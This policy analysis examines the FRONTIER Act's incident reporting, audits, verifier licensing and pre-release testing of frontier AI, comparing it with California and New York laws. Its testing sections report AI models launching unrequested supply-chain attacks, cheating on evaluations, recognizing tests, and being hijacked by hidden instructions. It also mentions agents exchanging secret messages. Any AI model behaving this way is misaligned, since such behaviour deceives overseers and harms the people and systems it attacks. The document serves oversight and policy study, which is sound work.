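The Under Secretary would receive the unredacted version, which improves on California's rule that the developer only has to keep it for five years. But section 4 gives the Under Secretary no procedure for ordering a company to restore redacted text. Section 5, on independent verification, allows only redactions that are "reasonably necessary" and lets officials ask the Under Secretary to review them. Extending those two rules to section 4 would take a few lines. Section 5 also exempts its reports from federal freedom-of-information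 requests. Section 4 has no such provision, so confidential incident reports would have to rely on the general exemptions, such as the one for trade secrets.

The maximum fine for breaking section 4 is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. A company earning $40 billion a year takes in about $110 million a day, so it could be fined at most $30 million for a report 30 days late, which is less than seven hours' revenue. For Alder, the invented company with $40 million in revenue over three years, the same fine would be three-quarters of its revenue for the whole period. Setting the maximum as a share of revenue, with a fixed minimum for companies that sell little, would treat both companies more sensibly.

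The US Attorney General, or a state attorney general who has opted in, could also ask a court to order compliance. For a large company, that order would probably matter more than a fine, because defying it would be contempt of court.

### Protecting the people who know

Employees are often the first to know that a report is late or a framework has been ignored. The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public, including employees, report an incident confidentially. But it would not protect employees from being fired for reporting, or require the Under Secretary to read reports from the public.

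SB 53 has much stronger whistleblower protections. It forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for telling the state Attorney General, federal authorities or their own managers about a serious danger or a breach of the law. Developers cannot use contracts to prevent these disclosures. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

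That protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed agents exchanging secret messages would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. New York's RAISE Act has no comparable protection. In Congress, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a separate bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in 2025, and Obernolte co-led it in the House. Obernolte's support should make adding that bill's protections to the FRONTIER Act one of the easier amendments.

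### What the states have learned so far

The table compares the FRONTIER Act with the two state laws whose deadlines differ most. Each covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

| Law | Who must publish a framework | Deadline for incident reports | Maximum fine | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in 36 months | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation per day | Frameworks due a year after enactment |
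| California SB 53 | Over $500 million revenue in the previous year | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Over $500 million revenue in the previous year | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 1 January 2027 |

Illinois's SB 315 shares the two states' definition of an incident, so a shorter deadline in any of the three states would not have led to the Hugging Face report. Arnold and Llerena also criticize state laws that restrict the sharing of internal-use assessments, because the federal government can usually act on a national security risk better than an Illinois agency can.

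The public documents that SB 53 requires are largely ones that the biggest developers were already publishing. The law accepts a system card, the technical report a company issues with a new model, as a transparency report if it contains the required information.

The public can see almost none of the confidential reporting under SB 53. California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) accepts incident reports and internal-use summaries through a channel described on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, and the law exempts both from public records requests. The office's first anonymized summary of incidents is not due until 1 January 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

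Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the OpenAI hack. OpenAI disclosed the hack voluntarily, as Anthropic and Meta did with similar incidents, and the law covered none of them. The FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary until 1 January 2028 to send Congress and the president a first anonymized summary of incidents, and it would not require a public version. Because there are only a handful of large developers, even anonymized figures could reveal who reported what, so the summary might contain very little. Publishing a count of reports by type every three months would at least show whether the system was receiving any.

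### Whether disclosure is enough for now

Brookings presents SB 53 as an attempt to start with structured transparency and gather evidence for later rules, without freezing a technology that many people consider valuable. This is a reasonable argument when regulators do not yet know which safeguards work, and disclosure costs much less than most alternatives. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes how Darren Kimura, who runs a company that makes AI control systems, responded to OpenAI's request for monitoring and stronger security during development. He said the cost would fall hardest on smaller developers and could protect OpenAI from competition, but he also thought the safeguards might be necessary.

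Disclosure may also be the easiest stage to pass. PYMNTS reported that Senator Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, was planning a bill in June on incident reporting alone, because he thought it would attract support from both parties and move faster than a broad package. Such a bill could include the better definition of an incident suggested above, even if Congress had not yet agreed on audits or emergency orders.

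A weakness of the argument from evidence is that it depends on disclosure laws to produce the evidence. In 2026 the most important facts came from a victim, voluntary statements and investigators who worked on OpenAI's terms. Better definitions would fix part of this, but the government would still need the compliance audit to learn whether a developer's account was true. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) calls SB 53 foundational but limited, and questions whether rules centered on disclosure can deal adequately with catastrophic risk.

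A report filed within 72 hours can also arrive too late. The Hugging Face attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions in a matter of hours, according to KQED. The models in that test finished their attack before any deadline in the bill could have expired. Reporting still helps the government prevent the next incident, and perhaps limit one that is still going on. California's government has also moved toward the view that reporting is not enough. Newsom vetoed testing and shutdown requirements in 2024 and signed a disclosure law in 2025. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that on 18 November 2026 the state recommended safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and emergency powers.

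## Setting up independent audits

Developers' disclosures under section 4 of the FRONTIER Act are all self-reported. The bill adds two outside checks: a yearly compliance audit for large developers (section 4(c)) and an adequacy assessment by an IVO for very large ones (section 5).

Suppose Cedar, the invented company in the top tier, has promised to test every new model for hacking ability and to monitor customers' use of any model that scores above a certain level. A compliance auditor would check that Cedar had run the tests and was monitoring use as promised. An IVO would have to judge whether the tests were hard enough to reveal a dangerous model and whether the monitoring would catch a determined attacker. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, compares a compliance audit to glancing at a student's essay to see that it is complete,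 and an adequacy assessment to judging its argument.

The June draft gave both jobs to a licensed IVO, according to Lori Trahan's office. The July bill separates them but still requires a very large developer to send the Under Secretary a summary of its IVO's determination on whether the developer followed its framework. No provision requires the IVO to make that determination. Congress could delete that reporting requirement, since the developer has to pay for a compliance audit anyway.

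### The yearly compliance audit

Under the bill before the US House of Representatives, a compliance auditor needs no license but must have demonstrated competence, including experience working with experts on frontier-model safety. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its framework, describes any material deviation and the reason for it, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

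The auditor must follow "generally accepted" methods, but frontier AI auditing is too new to have many. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes graded levels of assurance, from brief checks with limited access to continuous verification that could withstand a company's attempts to deceive the auditor. If each audit report stated its level, readers could judge how far to trust a clean result. The Under Secretary could require this under the power the bill grants to set report formats.

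The bill's audit timetable needs more work. A developer must publish its first framework and hire its first compliance auditor within a year of enactment. An auditor hired on the same day the framework is published would have no record of compliance to examine. The bill also sets no date for finishing the audit. A clearer rule would require a report within 15 months of the framework's publication, covering the first 12 months, and another every year after that.

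Two provisions conflict over how much of the report the government sees. Section 4(c) gives the Under Secretary only the redacted version, even on request. Section 4(f), the general rule on redactions, requires the company to send an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions. The general rule should prevail, because officials cannot judge a redaction without seeing what was removed.

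The auditor can demand timely access to records, staff and systems, but the developer may restrict note-taking and copying. Those limits protect trade secrets, but they can leave an auditor unable to support a finding the developer disputes. In section 5, a developer's restrictions on an IVO must be reasonable and narrowly tailored, and the IVO must describe any material limitation in its report. Congress should apply both rules to compliance audits.

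### How much safety is enough

An IVO has to decide whether a developer is achieving "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. In its simplest form, the test is whether the expected benefit B is greater than p × L, where p is the probability of a catastrophe with the safeguards in place and L is the loss it would cause.

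Suppose a model is worth $20 billion a year, and the only danger is that it might help someone start a pandemic that would kill a million people. At $13 million per life, roughly the value that US agencies use in cost-benefit studies, L is $13 trillion. The model passes if the yearly probability of the pandemic is below $20 billion divided by $13 trillion, or about 1 in 650. A model worth $200 billion a year would pass at any probability below about 1 in 65.

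Nobody can measure p that precisely. No AI system has caused a catastrophe of this kind, so p can't be calculated from past cases. Testers can find out whether a model gives useful advice about a pathogen, but they have to guess how many people would try to use the advice, how many would succeed, and how many would have succeeded without it. If one expert puts p at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 10,000, the $20 billion model fails on the higher estimate and passes easily on the lower one. Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who helped devise the IVO model, concedes in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026) that testers "still can't say when we've tested enough to call a system safe".

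The benefits are uncertain too, and most of the forecasts would come from the developer, which gains from high ones.

Even with perfect figures, the test would set no ceiling on risk, so a company could justify weaker safeguards for a more profitable model. It would also pass a model whose developer had skipped a cheap precaution. For example, the $200 billion model with a pandemic risk of 1 in 100 has an expected loss of $130 billion a year. A $10 million filter that halved the risk would prevent $65 billion of that loss, but the model would pass without it.

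Congress could add a maximum probability for each kind of catastrophe, and a duty to adopt any precaution that costs much less than the harm it is likely to prevent. The duty would be easier to apply than the overall test, because an IVO can try to break into a system with and without a safeguard and compare the results. That takes less guesswork than estimating the total chance of disaster.

The bill should also specify who chooses the assumptions behind risk estimates. In the June draft, according to Hadfield's Washington Examiner article, CAISI would have set the acceptable level of risk with help from the White House science office, national security agencies and outside experts. In the July bill, each IVO proposes its own benchmarks and methods, subject to the Under Secretary's approval and minimum requirements. If one IVO assumes that ten people a year would try to misuse a model and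 another assumes a thousand, their risk estimates could differ a hundredfold, and a developer could hire the one that assumes fewer. The Under Secretary could prevent this by publishing assumptions for all IVOs to use.

### Getting and losing a license

The Under Secretary would have 180 days from enactment to write the licensing rules. An applicant would submit a plan describing its test methods, how it would keep them current, how it would recommend fixes and check that developers made them, and the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. Before granting a license, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that its plan is adequate to "ensure" that the models it assesses achieve acceptable mitigation.

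No applicant could meet either condition if it were read strictly. An IVO is paid by AI developers, so it cannot be wholly independent of the industry, and it can only recommend changes, so it cannot ensure that a model is safe. The rules should define independence in terms a real organization can satisfy, such as owning no shares in developers and doing no other work for them. They should also require methods good enough to detect inadequate safeguards.

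An IVO can demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems, including those involved in internal use. Outside investigators got much less after the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI set the limits of their inquiry. An IVO could have asked for records of the irregular activity in May, and OpenAI would have risked a fine of up to $1 million for each day it refused. "Systems" probably includes the models themselves, but the bill should specifically include versions without safeguards, which testers need to measure what a model could do if its safeguards failed.

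A drafting slip weakens enforcement. The list of breaches for which a developer can be fined includes subsection (k), which only lets state attorneys general opt in to receive reports. It omits subsection (l), which requires developers to keep assessment records for at least five years. A developer that destroyed those records would face no fine under section 5.

The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's license if the IVO submitted a misleading plan, departed seriously from it, lost its independence, let its methods become obsolete or broke its other duties under section 5. The Under Secretary must also revoke the license if models that the IVO verified turn out not to meet the standard, unless the IVO shows that it reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

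This exception gives IVOs a good reason to report problems, but it also encourages them to list every conceivable weakness to protect themselves. A developer could receive 200 recommendations in which the serious ones are hard to find. The Under Secretary should require IVOs to rank their findings by severity.

Revocation is also a blunt penalty. The bill forbids an IVO from knowingly making a material misrepresentation but provides no fine for doing so. If there were only two or three IVOs, revoking one license could leave Cedar with nobody to assess it, and officials might tolerate poor work to avoid that. They would also need smaller penalties, such as fines and bans on individual assessors.

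### Immunity from lawsuits

Victims of a catastrophe would usually be unable to sue the IVO that assessed the model. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's willful misconduct, a term the bill takes from the law that protects vaccine makers and others during health emergencies. Victims would need clear and convincing evidence, and could not demand documents until the IVO had a chance to seek dismissal of the case. An IVO that acted consistently with its obligations could not be guilty of willful misconduct.

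The exception does not cover property or financial losses. A hospital chain that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack would have no claim against the IVO, even if the IVO had deliberately falsified its report.

The June draft already contained immunity for IVOs. Without it, few organizations would apply for a license, because one mistake could ruin them. Under the bill's definition, property damage from a catastrophe starts at $1 billion, far more than a small nonprofit could pay. But lawsuits can expose bad work that a regulator missed, and with immunity this broad, the threat of losing their license is almost the only check on IVOs.

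A cap on damages would be a better compromise. Congress could allow claims for gross negligence up to ten times the IVO's fee. An IVO paid $5 million by a developer would then risk up to $50 million, which it might be able to insure. Deliberate falsification should have no protection. The bill gives no immunity to the compliance auditor, who has the easier job.

### One assessment by the calendar

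The table follows a report on Cedar that its IVO delivers on 1 March. Each date after that is the latest the bill allows.

| Day | Date | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 March | The IVO sends its report to Cedar and the Under Secretary at the same time |
| 14 | 15 March | Cedar tells the IVO what it has done or will do about the recommendations |
| 21 | 22 March | The IVO gives Cedar a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate |
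| 30 | 31 March | Cedar files its response and the opinion with the Under Secretary, and publishes a summary and a redacted report |

The IVO sends its opinion only to Cedar. If it rejects Cedar's plan on 22 March, the Under Secretary may not find out until 31 March. An adverse opinion does not by itself stop Cedar from using or releasing the model. The IVO should send the opinion to both Cedar and the Under Secretary, as it does with the report.

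If an official thinks Cedar has blacked out too much, the Under Secretary has 30 days to review the redactions. The bill requires a decision on whether they were proper but does not expressly require Cedar to restore the text.

Suppose Cedar then improves the model, and the IVO determines on 10 May that its favorable finding from March is no longer valid. The IVO has seven days to send a supplemental report to Cedar and the Under Secretary. If it sends the report on 17 May, Cedar must reply to the IVO by 24 May, the IVO must give its opinion by 31 May, and Cedar must file both with the Under Secretary by 7 June. The publication rule covers only regular reports, so the favorable March report could remain the latest one available to the public until the next regular report, perhaps in the fall. Congress should require at least a public notice that the IVO has withdrawn a finding.

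If the IVO determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours, or by 13 May in this example, so that the Secretary can consider an emergency order. But this duty applies only if the model "fails to achieve acceptable levels" of mitigation. Under the bill's test, a very valuable model could pose an imminent risk and still pass because its benefits outweighed the risk, and the IVO would then have no duty to tell the Secretary. Removing the condition that the model must fail the test would let the Secretary weigh the benefits instead.

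### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Cedar would choose and pay its IVO and, as far as the bill provides, could replace it after a bad report. This may matter more than anything else in section 5, because an assessor has a reason not to upset a company it depends on for income.

The best evidence comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where the law made certain factories hire private auditors each year to measure their emissions. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year randomized trial with the state regulator and published it in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Of 473 factories, 240 kept the old system. For the other 233, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technicians repeated some of the measurements,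 and in the second year the auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Auditors in the old system reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, but 59 percent actually did. Auditors in the new system were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so hiring more honest people doesn't fully explain the difference. Pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical variation between factories.

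The trial tested these changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Pollution is also easier to check than AI safety. A technician can remeasure a chimney's emissions and compare the result with a legal limit, while two competent IVOs could honestly disagree about whether a safeguard is good enough. But someone else could reproduce the results of much of an IVO's work, such as running tests on a model or checking who can access its weights.

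The FRONTIER Act would set up a system close to Gujarat's old one, with a license requirement added. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings, which could serve the same purpose as the repeat measurements, but would not be required to do so. The bill bans payment that depends on the result for compliance audits but not for IVOs, and it leaves IVOs' conflicts of interest to regulation.

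Financial auditing offers a second comparison. Enron, an energy company that had hidden huge debts, collapsed in 2001. The year before, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and about $27 million from other work for the company. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Under the Act, companies still pay their auditors, but a committee of independent directors must choose and oversee them. Auditors may not sell most kinds of consulting to companies they audit, and the lead partner must change every five years. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms and can fine them.

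These rules are stricter than anything in the FRONTIER Act's text, though the Under Secretary could adopt some of them for IVOs. Even so, the rules have not made financial audits reliable. The board's staff found that in about 46 percent of the audits they inspected in 2023, the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion on some important point. The accounts were not necessarily wrong, and the inspectors deliberately select many risky audits. Still, AI assessors would start with far less experience than financial auditors and no settled standards.

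Supporters of IVOs expect competition to keep quality high. King traces the idea to a 2023 proposal by Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic for "regulatory markets", in which governments set goals and licensed private regulators compete to meet them. He argues that no developer would want an IVO that charged more or was known to be slow or incompetent, and that the risk of losing a license would discourage biased work. Gujarat's auditors also competed on price, but their customers wanted clean reports. King's argument therefore depends heavily on the risk of losing a license, and on whether anyone would notice poor work.

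Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the IVO model with Hadfield and has promoted it to states and Congress, says competing verifiers can improve their methods faster than lawmakers can rewrite a statute. It says it is funded by philanthropists and takes no money from AI companies, but it is still recommending its own design. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, wants verifiers to be "accountable for real-world outcomes". Catastrophes are rare, though, so a careless IVO could verify models for ten years without one. Repeat assessments would expose bad work much sooner.

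Congress could keep private IVOs but no longer let developers choose their own. The Under Secretary would collect a fee from each very large developer, as the bill already allows at registration, and assign it an IVO for three years. A developer could object to an assignment over a conflict of interest. A second IVO would repeat part of the work in a random sample of assessments. With five very large developers and two reports a year on each, checking one report in five would require only two of these partial repeats a year. IVOs would still compete if the Under Secretary gave more assignments to those whose findings held up.

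Developers could fairly object that they would have to let more outsiders near their most sensitive systems, and that an IVO that did not have to win their business might be slow or expensive. If Congress lets developers choose their own IVOs for these reasons, the bill should at least adopt the main post-Enron rules, ban payment that depends on results, and require developers to explain to the Under Secretary why they are replacing an IVO.

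### Who could do the work now

Few organizations could qualify as IVOs today. In her Washington Examiner article, Hadfield names METR, Apollo Research and Transluce as sources of the strongest independent work, and describes them as small groups that depend on whatever access they can negotiate. She argues that mandatory verification would draw money and talent into the field, which is one reason she prefers private verifiers to simply giving CAISI more money. King expects recruits from AI companies, insurers and national AI safety institutes. People from AI companies know the systems best, but they may own shares in the companies they assess, have former colleagues there or go on to work there. A waiting period and a ban on holding shares would address some of these conflicts of interest but make recruitment harder.

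Section 7 of the bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, report every year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and what threatens their independence.

The bill gives the market time to grow by allowing a very large developer a year to hire an IVO after the Under Secretary first licenses one with room for a client. If the bill became law on 1 July 2027, the licensing rules would be due on 28 December 2027. If the first license followed six months later, developers would have until about the end of June 2029, and the first regular report might not arrive until the end of that year. The bill sets no deadline for the first license, so a slow Under Secretary could delay the whole system indefinitely.

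Until then, outside audits depend mostly on company promises. The White House accord is voluntary, and AP notes that Trump has encouraged "self-policing". An auditor hired under the accord would have only the access its contract allowed, and the company would face no statutory fine for withholding records.

Anthropic has also promised to have outside evaluators work inside the company. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the commitment in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. An embedded evaluator could notice a problem on the day it appeared instead of waiting for a six-monthly report. But the arrangement depends on the company's consent, and someone who works beside the same engineers every day may become reluctant to criticize them. A law could keep evaluators on site every day, give them a right of access and a duty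 to report to the government, and require them to rotate regularly.

State law will reach this stage more slowly. Illinois's SB 315 includes audit provisions, but California's two new auditing laws set dates in 2028 and 2029. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan's outline of her revised federal bill would leave stronger state rules on third-party audits in place, while the July version would block new ones.

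Political support for independent audits is stronger than the capacity to conduct them. In September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, endorsed the FRONTIER Act's requirement for independent audits, though the company backed only parts of the bill. It was OpenAI's first support for a federal mandate of this kind, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that both large developers and safety advocates supported third-party auditing. These groups may still disagree about who picks the auditor, since a developer can support mandatory audits but want to choose its own auditor.

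Trahan's revision would also make auditing harder. Lau and colleagues report that it would extend disclosure and audits to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors largely without people. Auditing yearly samples of records would not suit work that changes from week to week and that few people at the company follow closely. Auditors would need continuous access to the logs of what the AI systems did, and probably their own AI tools to read them.

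## Testing models before release

The FRONTIER Act does not require pre-deployment evaluations, so a drafter who wants to require them has to start from the government's voluntary programs and what testers have learned so far.

### How an evaluation runs

The simplest trigger is a planned release. Suppose Cedar, the invented company in the bill's top tier, wants to release a model on 1 September. A statute could require Cedar to notify the testers 60 days earlier, on 3 July, and give them the finished model 30 days earlier, on 2 August. The statute would also need a rule for late changes. If Cedar retrains the model on 20 August, that should restart the 30 days only if the change could make the model more capable or weaken its safeguards.

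Testers need at least two versions of the model. The customer version has safeguards, such as training to refuse dangerous requests and filters that block them. Testers try to get past these safeguards, which is called red-teaming. They also need a version without safeguards, as an IVO does, because testers who see only the customer version cannot tell a harmless model from a dangerous one that usually refuses dangerous requests.

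Testers rarely need their own copy of the weights, and a second copy could also be stolen. They can work on the developer's servers as long as they can fine-tune the model there, because a thief could fine-tune a stolen copy. They also need to see the reasoning that many models write out before answering, because it may show that a model found the answer key or treated the exercise as a test.

Testing agents, which are AI systems that carry out many steps on their own, requires checking more than the final result. Sayash Kapoor, who studies agent evaluations, told AP that an agent could book the correct flight and still make a huge mistake on the way, which testers would see only by checking every step. Tests also need to cover long conversations, because a user can change the context little by little until the model gives harmful information. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech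 companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes an Anthropic paper of 13 November, which argued that tests with a single prompt may not reveal how a model behaves in real use.

Tests should cover the dangers in the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which in the FRONTIER Act covers weapons, unsupervised crime and loss of control. The developer and the agency would see the full results. The public could see a summary of who tested the model, for how long, with what access, and which dangers they found, without details that would help an attacker.

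### The June 2026 executive order

Federal testing policy is based on the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up a testing program in consultation with the Commerce Department and White House officials.

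The order covers only hacking ability, so it would not cover a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking. The agencies must develop a classified process for measuring hacking ability and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the order has no compute threshold, so it could cover a small model that is very good at hacking.

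Under a voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies. If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. They get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The 30 days end when the partners get the model, which may be before the public does. BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that a May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14.

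A developer can decline to take part at any point. The order sets no minimum testing period and does not require the developer to fix what the testers find. Section 3(c) also rules out using the section to create a mandatory license or clearance for new models.

The agencies met their deadline but did not publish the framework. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. According to Fortune (2026), companies that attended a White House meeting agreed to the arrangement, while the public and much of the industry did not know which models it covered or who the trusted partners were. A smaller developer that was not at the meeting had little basis for planning a release date.

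The NSA wants a larger role. In August, DiMolfetta (*NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, 2026) reported that the agency's deputy director would not name the participating companies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no outside expert can catch mistakes. Secrecy makes this worse, because a developer that disagrees with a designation may not know what the NSA measured.

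### CAISI's agreements and capacity

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, has worked with developers for longer. It signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The agreements provide for tests before and after release, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*, which summarizes the government's press release. They are voluntary, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes their focus as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. They cover more dangers than the June order does, but the order put the NSA in charge of deciding which models it covers.

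The administration renamed the office the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) after Trump told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the center's new director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and that his successor resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute is now also its acting director. Two former officials told AP that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices.

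The center's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. If five developers each released four models a year, and the center spent its whole budget on testing them, it would have $500,000 per model. The June discussion draft would have given the center ten times its current budget. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a separate Obernolte bill that would write the center into law and authorize money for it. A House committee advanced the bill on 25 June. Even if it became law, Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

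CAISI used to publish some of its results. In late 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it released joint reports with British testers on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In September 2025 it published a comparison of American models with those of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. When testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. R1-0528 was already on the market when it was tested, though, and DeepSeek had no agreement with CAISI.

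The center has since stopped publishing its reports on how safely models perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. But on 28 October one of its partners, the data company Scale AI, released 600 chemistry questions that it had developed with the center, all about knowledge with both harmless and dangerous uses. Scale tested about 30 models, which answered about half of the questions correctly on average, and the best got about 67 percent. Models usually answered even when they recognized that a question could have a dangerous use, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

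Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the test questions have to stay out of models' training data, because a model that has seen them can do well on the test without having the general ability. This is a good reason to keep the questions secret, but not to withhold the scores.

### What the tests have found

The clearest published results come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government. In April 2026 it gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a simulated company network to attack. Taking over the network required 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all of them, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result does not show that the model could take over a well-defended network.

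Ten attempts are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely. With 3 successes in 10 attempts, a standard 95 percent confidence interval is about 7 to 65 percent. AISI would have needed about 80 attempts to estimate the rate to within 10 percentage points. But even one success showed that the model could carry out the whole attack, and for some dangers an official may not need to know more than that.

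AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyberattack filters switched off. In 29.2 percent of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others will install) that nobody had asked for, against targets outside its assignment. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3 percent of runs. The tests were simulated, so no real system was at risk.

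Government testers with unusual access produced both results, and each gave officials information that the developer's sales figures or audit records would not. The Mythos test measured whether a model could attack when told to, while the Astra test measured how often a model attacked without being told to, which matters more for loss of control. A statute that mentioned only "dangerous capabilities" might leave out tests like the Astra one, so it should also cover a model's behavior.

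The institute reported the Astra results on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began releasing the model, which made them less useful. Officials and the developer may have known the results earlier, but customers did not. A mandate could require the public summary to be published on the day of release.

### Why a pass mark is hard to write

If Congress banned the sale of any model that carried out unrequested attacks in more than 10 percent of test runs, GPT-6 Astra would fail and GPT-5.6 Sol would pass. But the 10 percent threshold is arbitrary, and testers could change both scores by making the simulated targets easier or harder to reach. The filters were also off during the tests, so the scores don't measure how often customers would see the same behavior.

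A more basic problem is that a model's test result can depend on how the tester scores cheating, as METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, found in June 2026. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Different ways of scoring the runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated gave time horizons of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The figure is higher when cheated tasks count as successes than when they count as failures. If the legal limit were 40 hours, the model would pass on the first figure and fail on the other two.

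Neither way of scoring is obviously right. A model that finds the answer key may be unable to do the task, but it can find things its developer meant to hide. METR had also warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure a time horizon above 16 hours, so the two higher figures, both above that limit, were unreliable.

Cheating is common enough to affect most tests of agents. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports results from CheatBench, a test by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. The probability of cheating ranged from 11 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 percent for xAI's Grok. Mantas Mazeika, a researcher on the project, said that simple instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes reduce it. One line in the instructions could therefore change whether a model passes. Rules for a legally required test would have to fix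 the instructions as well as the passing score, and require testers to report results both with cheating counted as success and with it counted as failure.

**Recognizing a test.** A model may behave differently if it recognizes a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. The study did not show that models behaved better when they recognized a test, but if a model did, its score would be a poor guide to its behavior with customers. Newer models are probably at least as good at telling the difference.

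Testers can make their simulations more realistic, search the model's written reasoning for signs that it recognized the test, and compare its test behavior with records of ordinary use. None of these methods is conclusive, because a model's written reasoning may not include everything that affects its answer. A report should state how often the model appeared to recognize the test, so that officials can give less weight to a good score.

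A model's test score depends partly on how hard the testers try. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute published an experiment on hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Existing attacks succeeded against an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11 percent of the time. After red-teamers developed new attacks for that model, the rate rose to 81 percent. The model had not changed, so a law that accepted the first result would have treated it as much safer than it was.

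Models change after release when developers connect them to new tools, let them work longer or fine-tune them. Any change that requires a new transparency report under the FRONTIER Act could also require a new test. For a model with open weights, testers would have to try to remove its safeguards by fine-tuning it before release.

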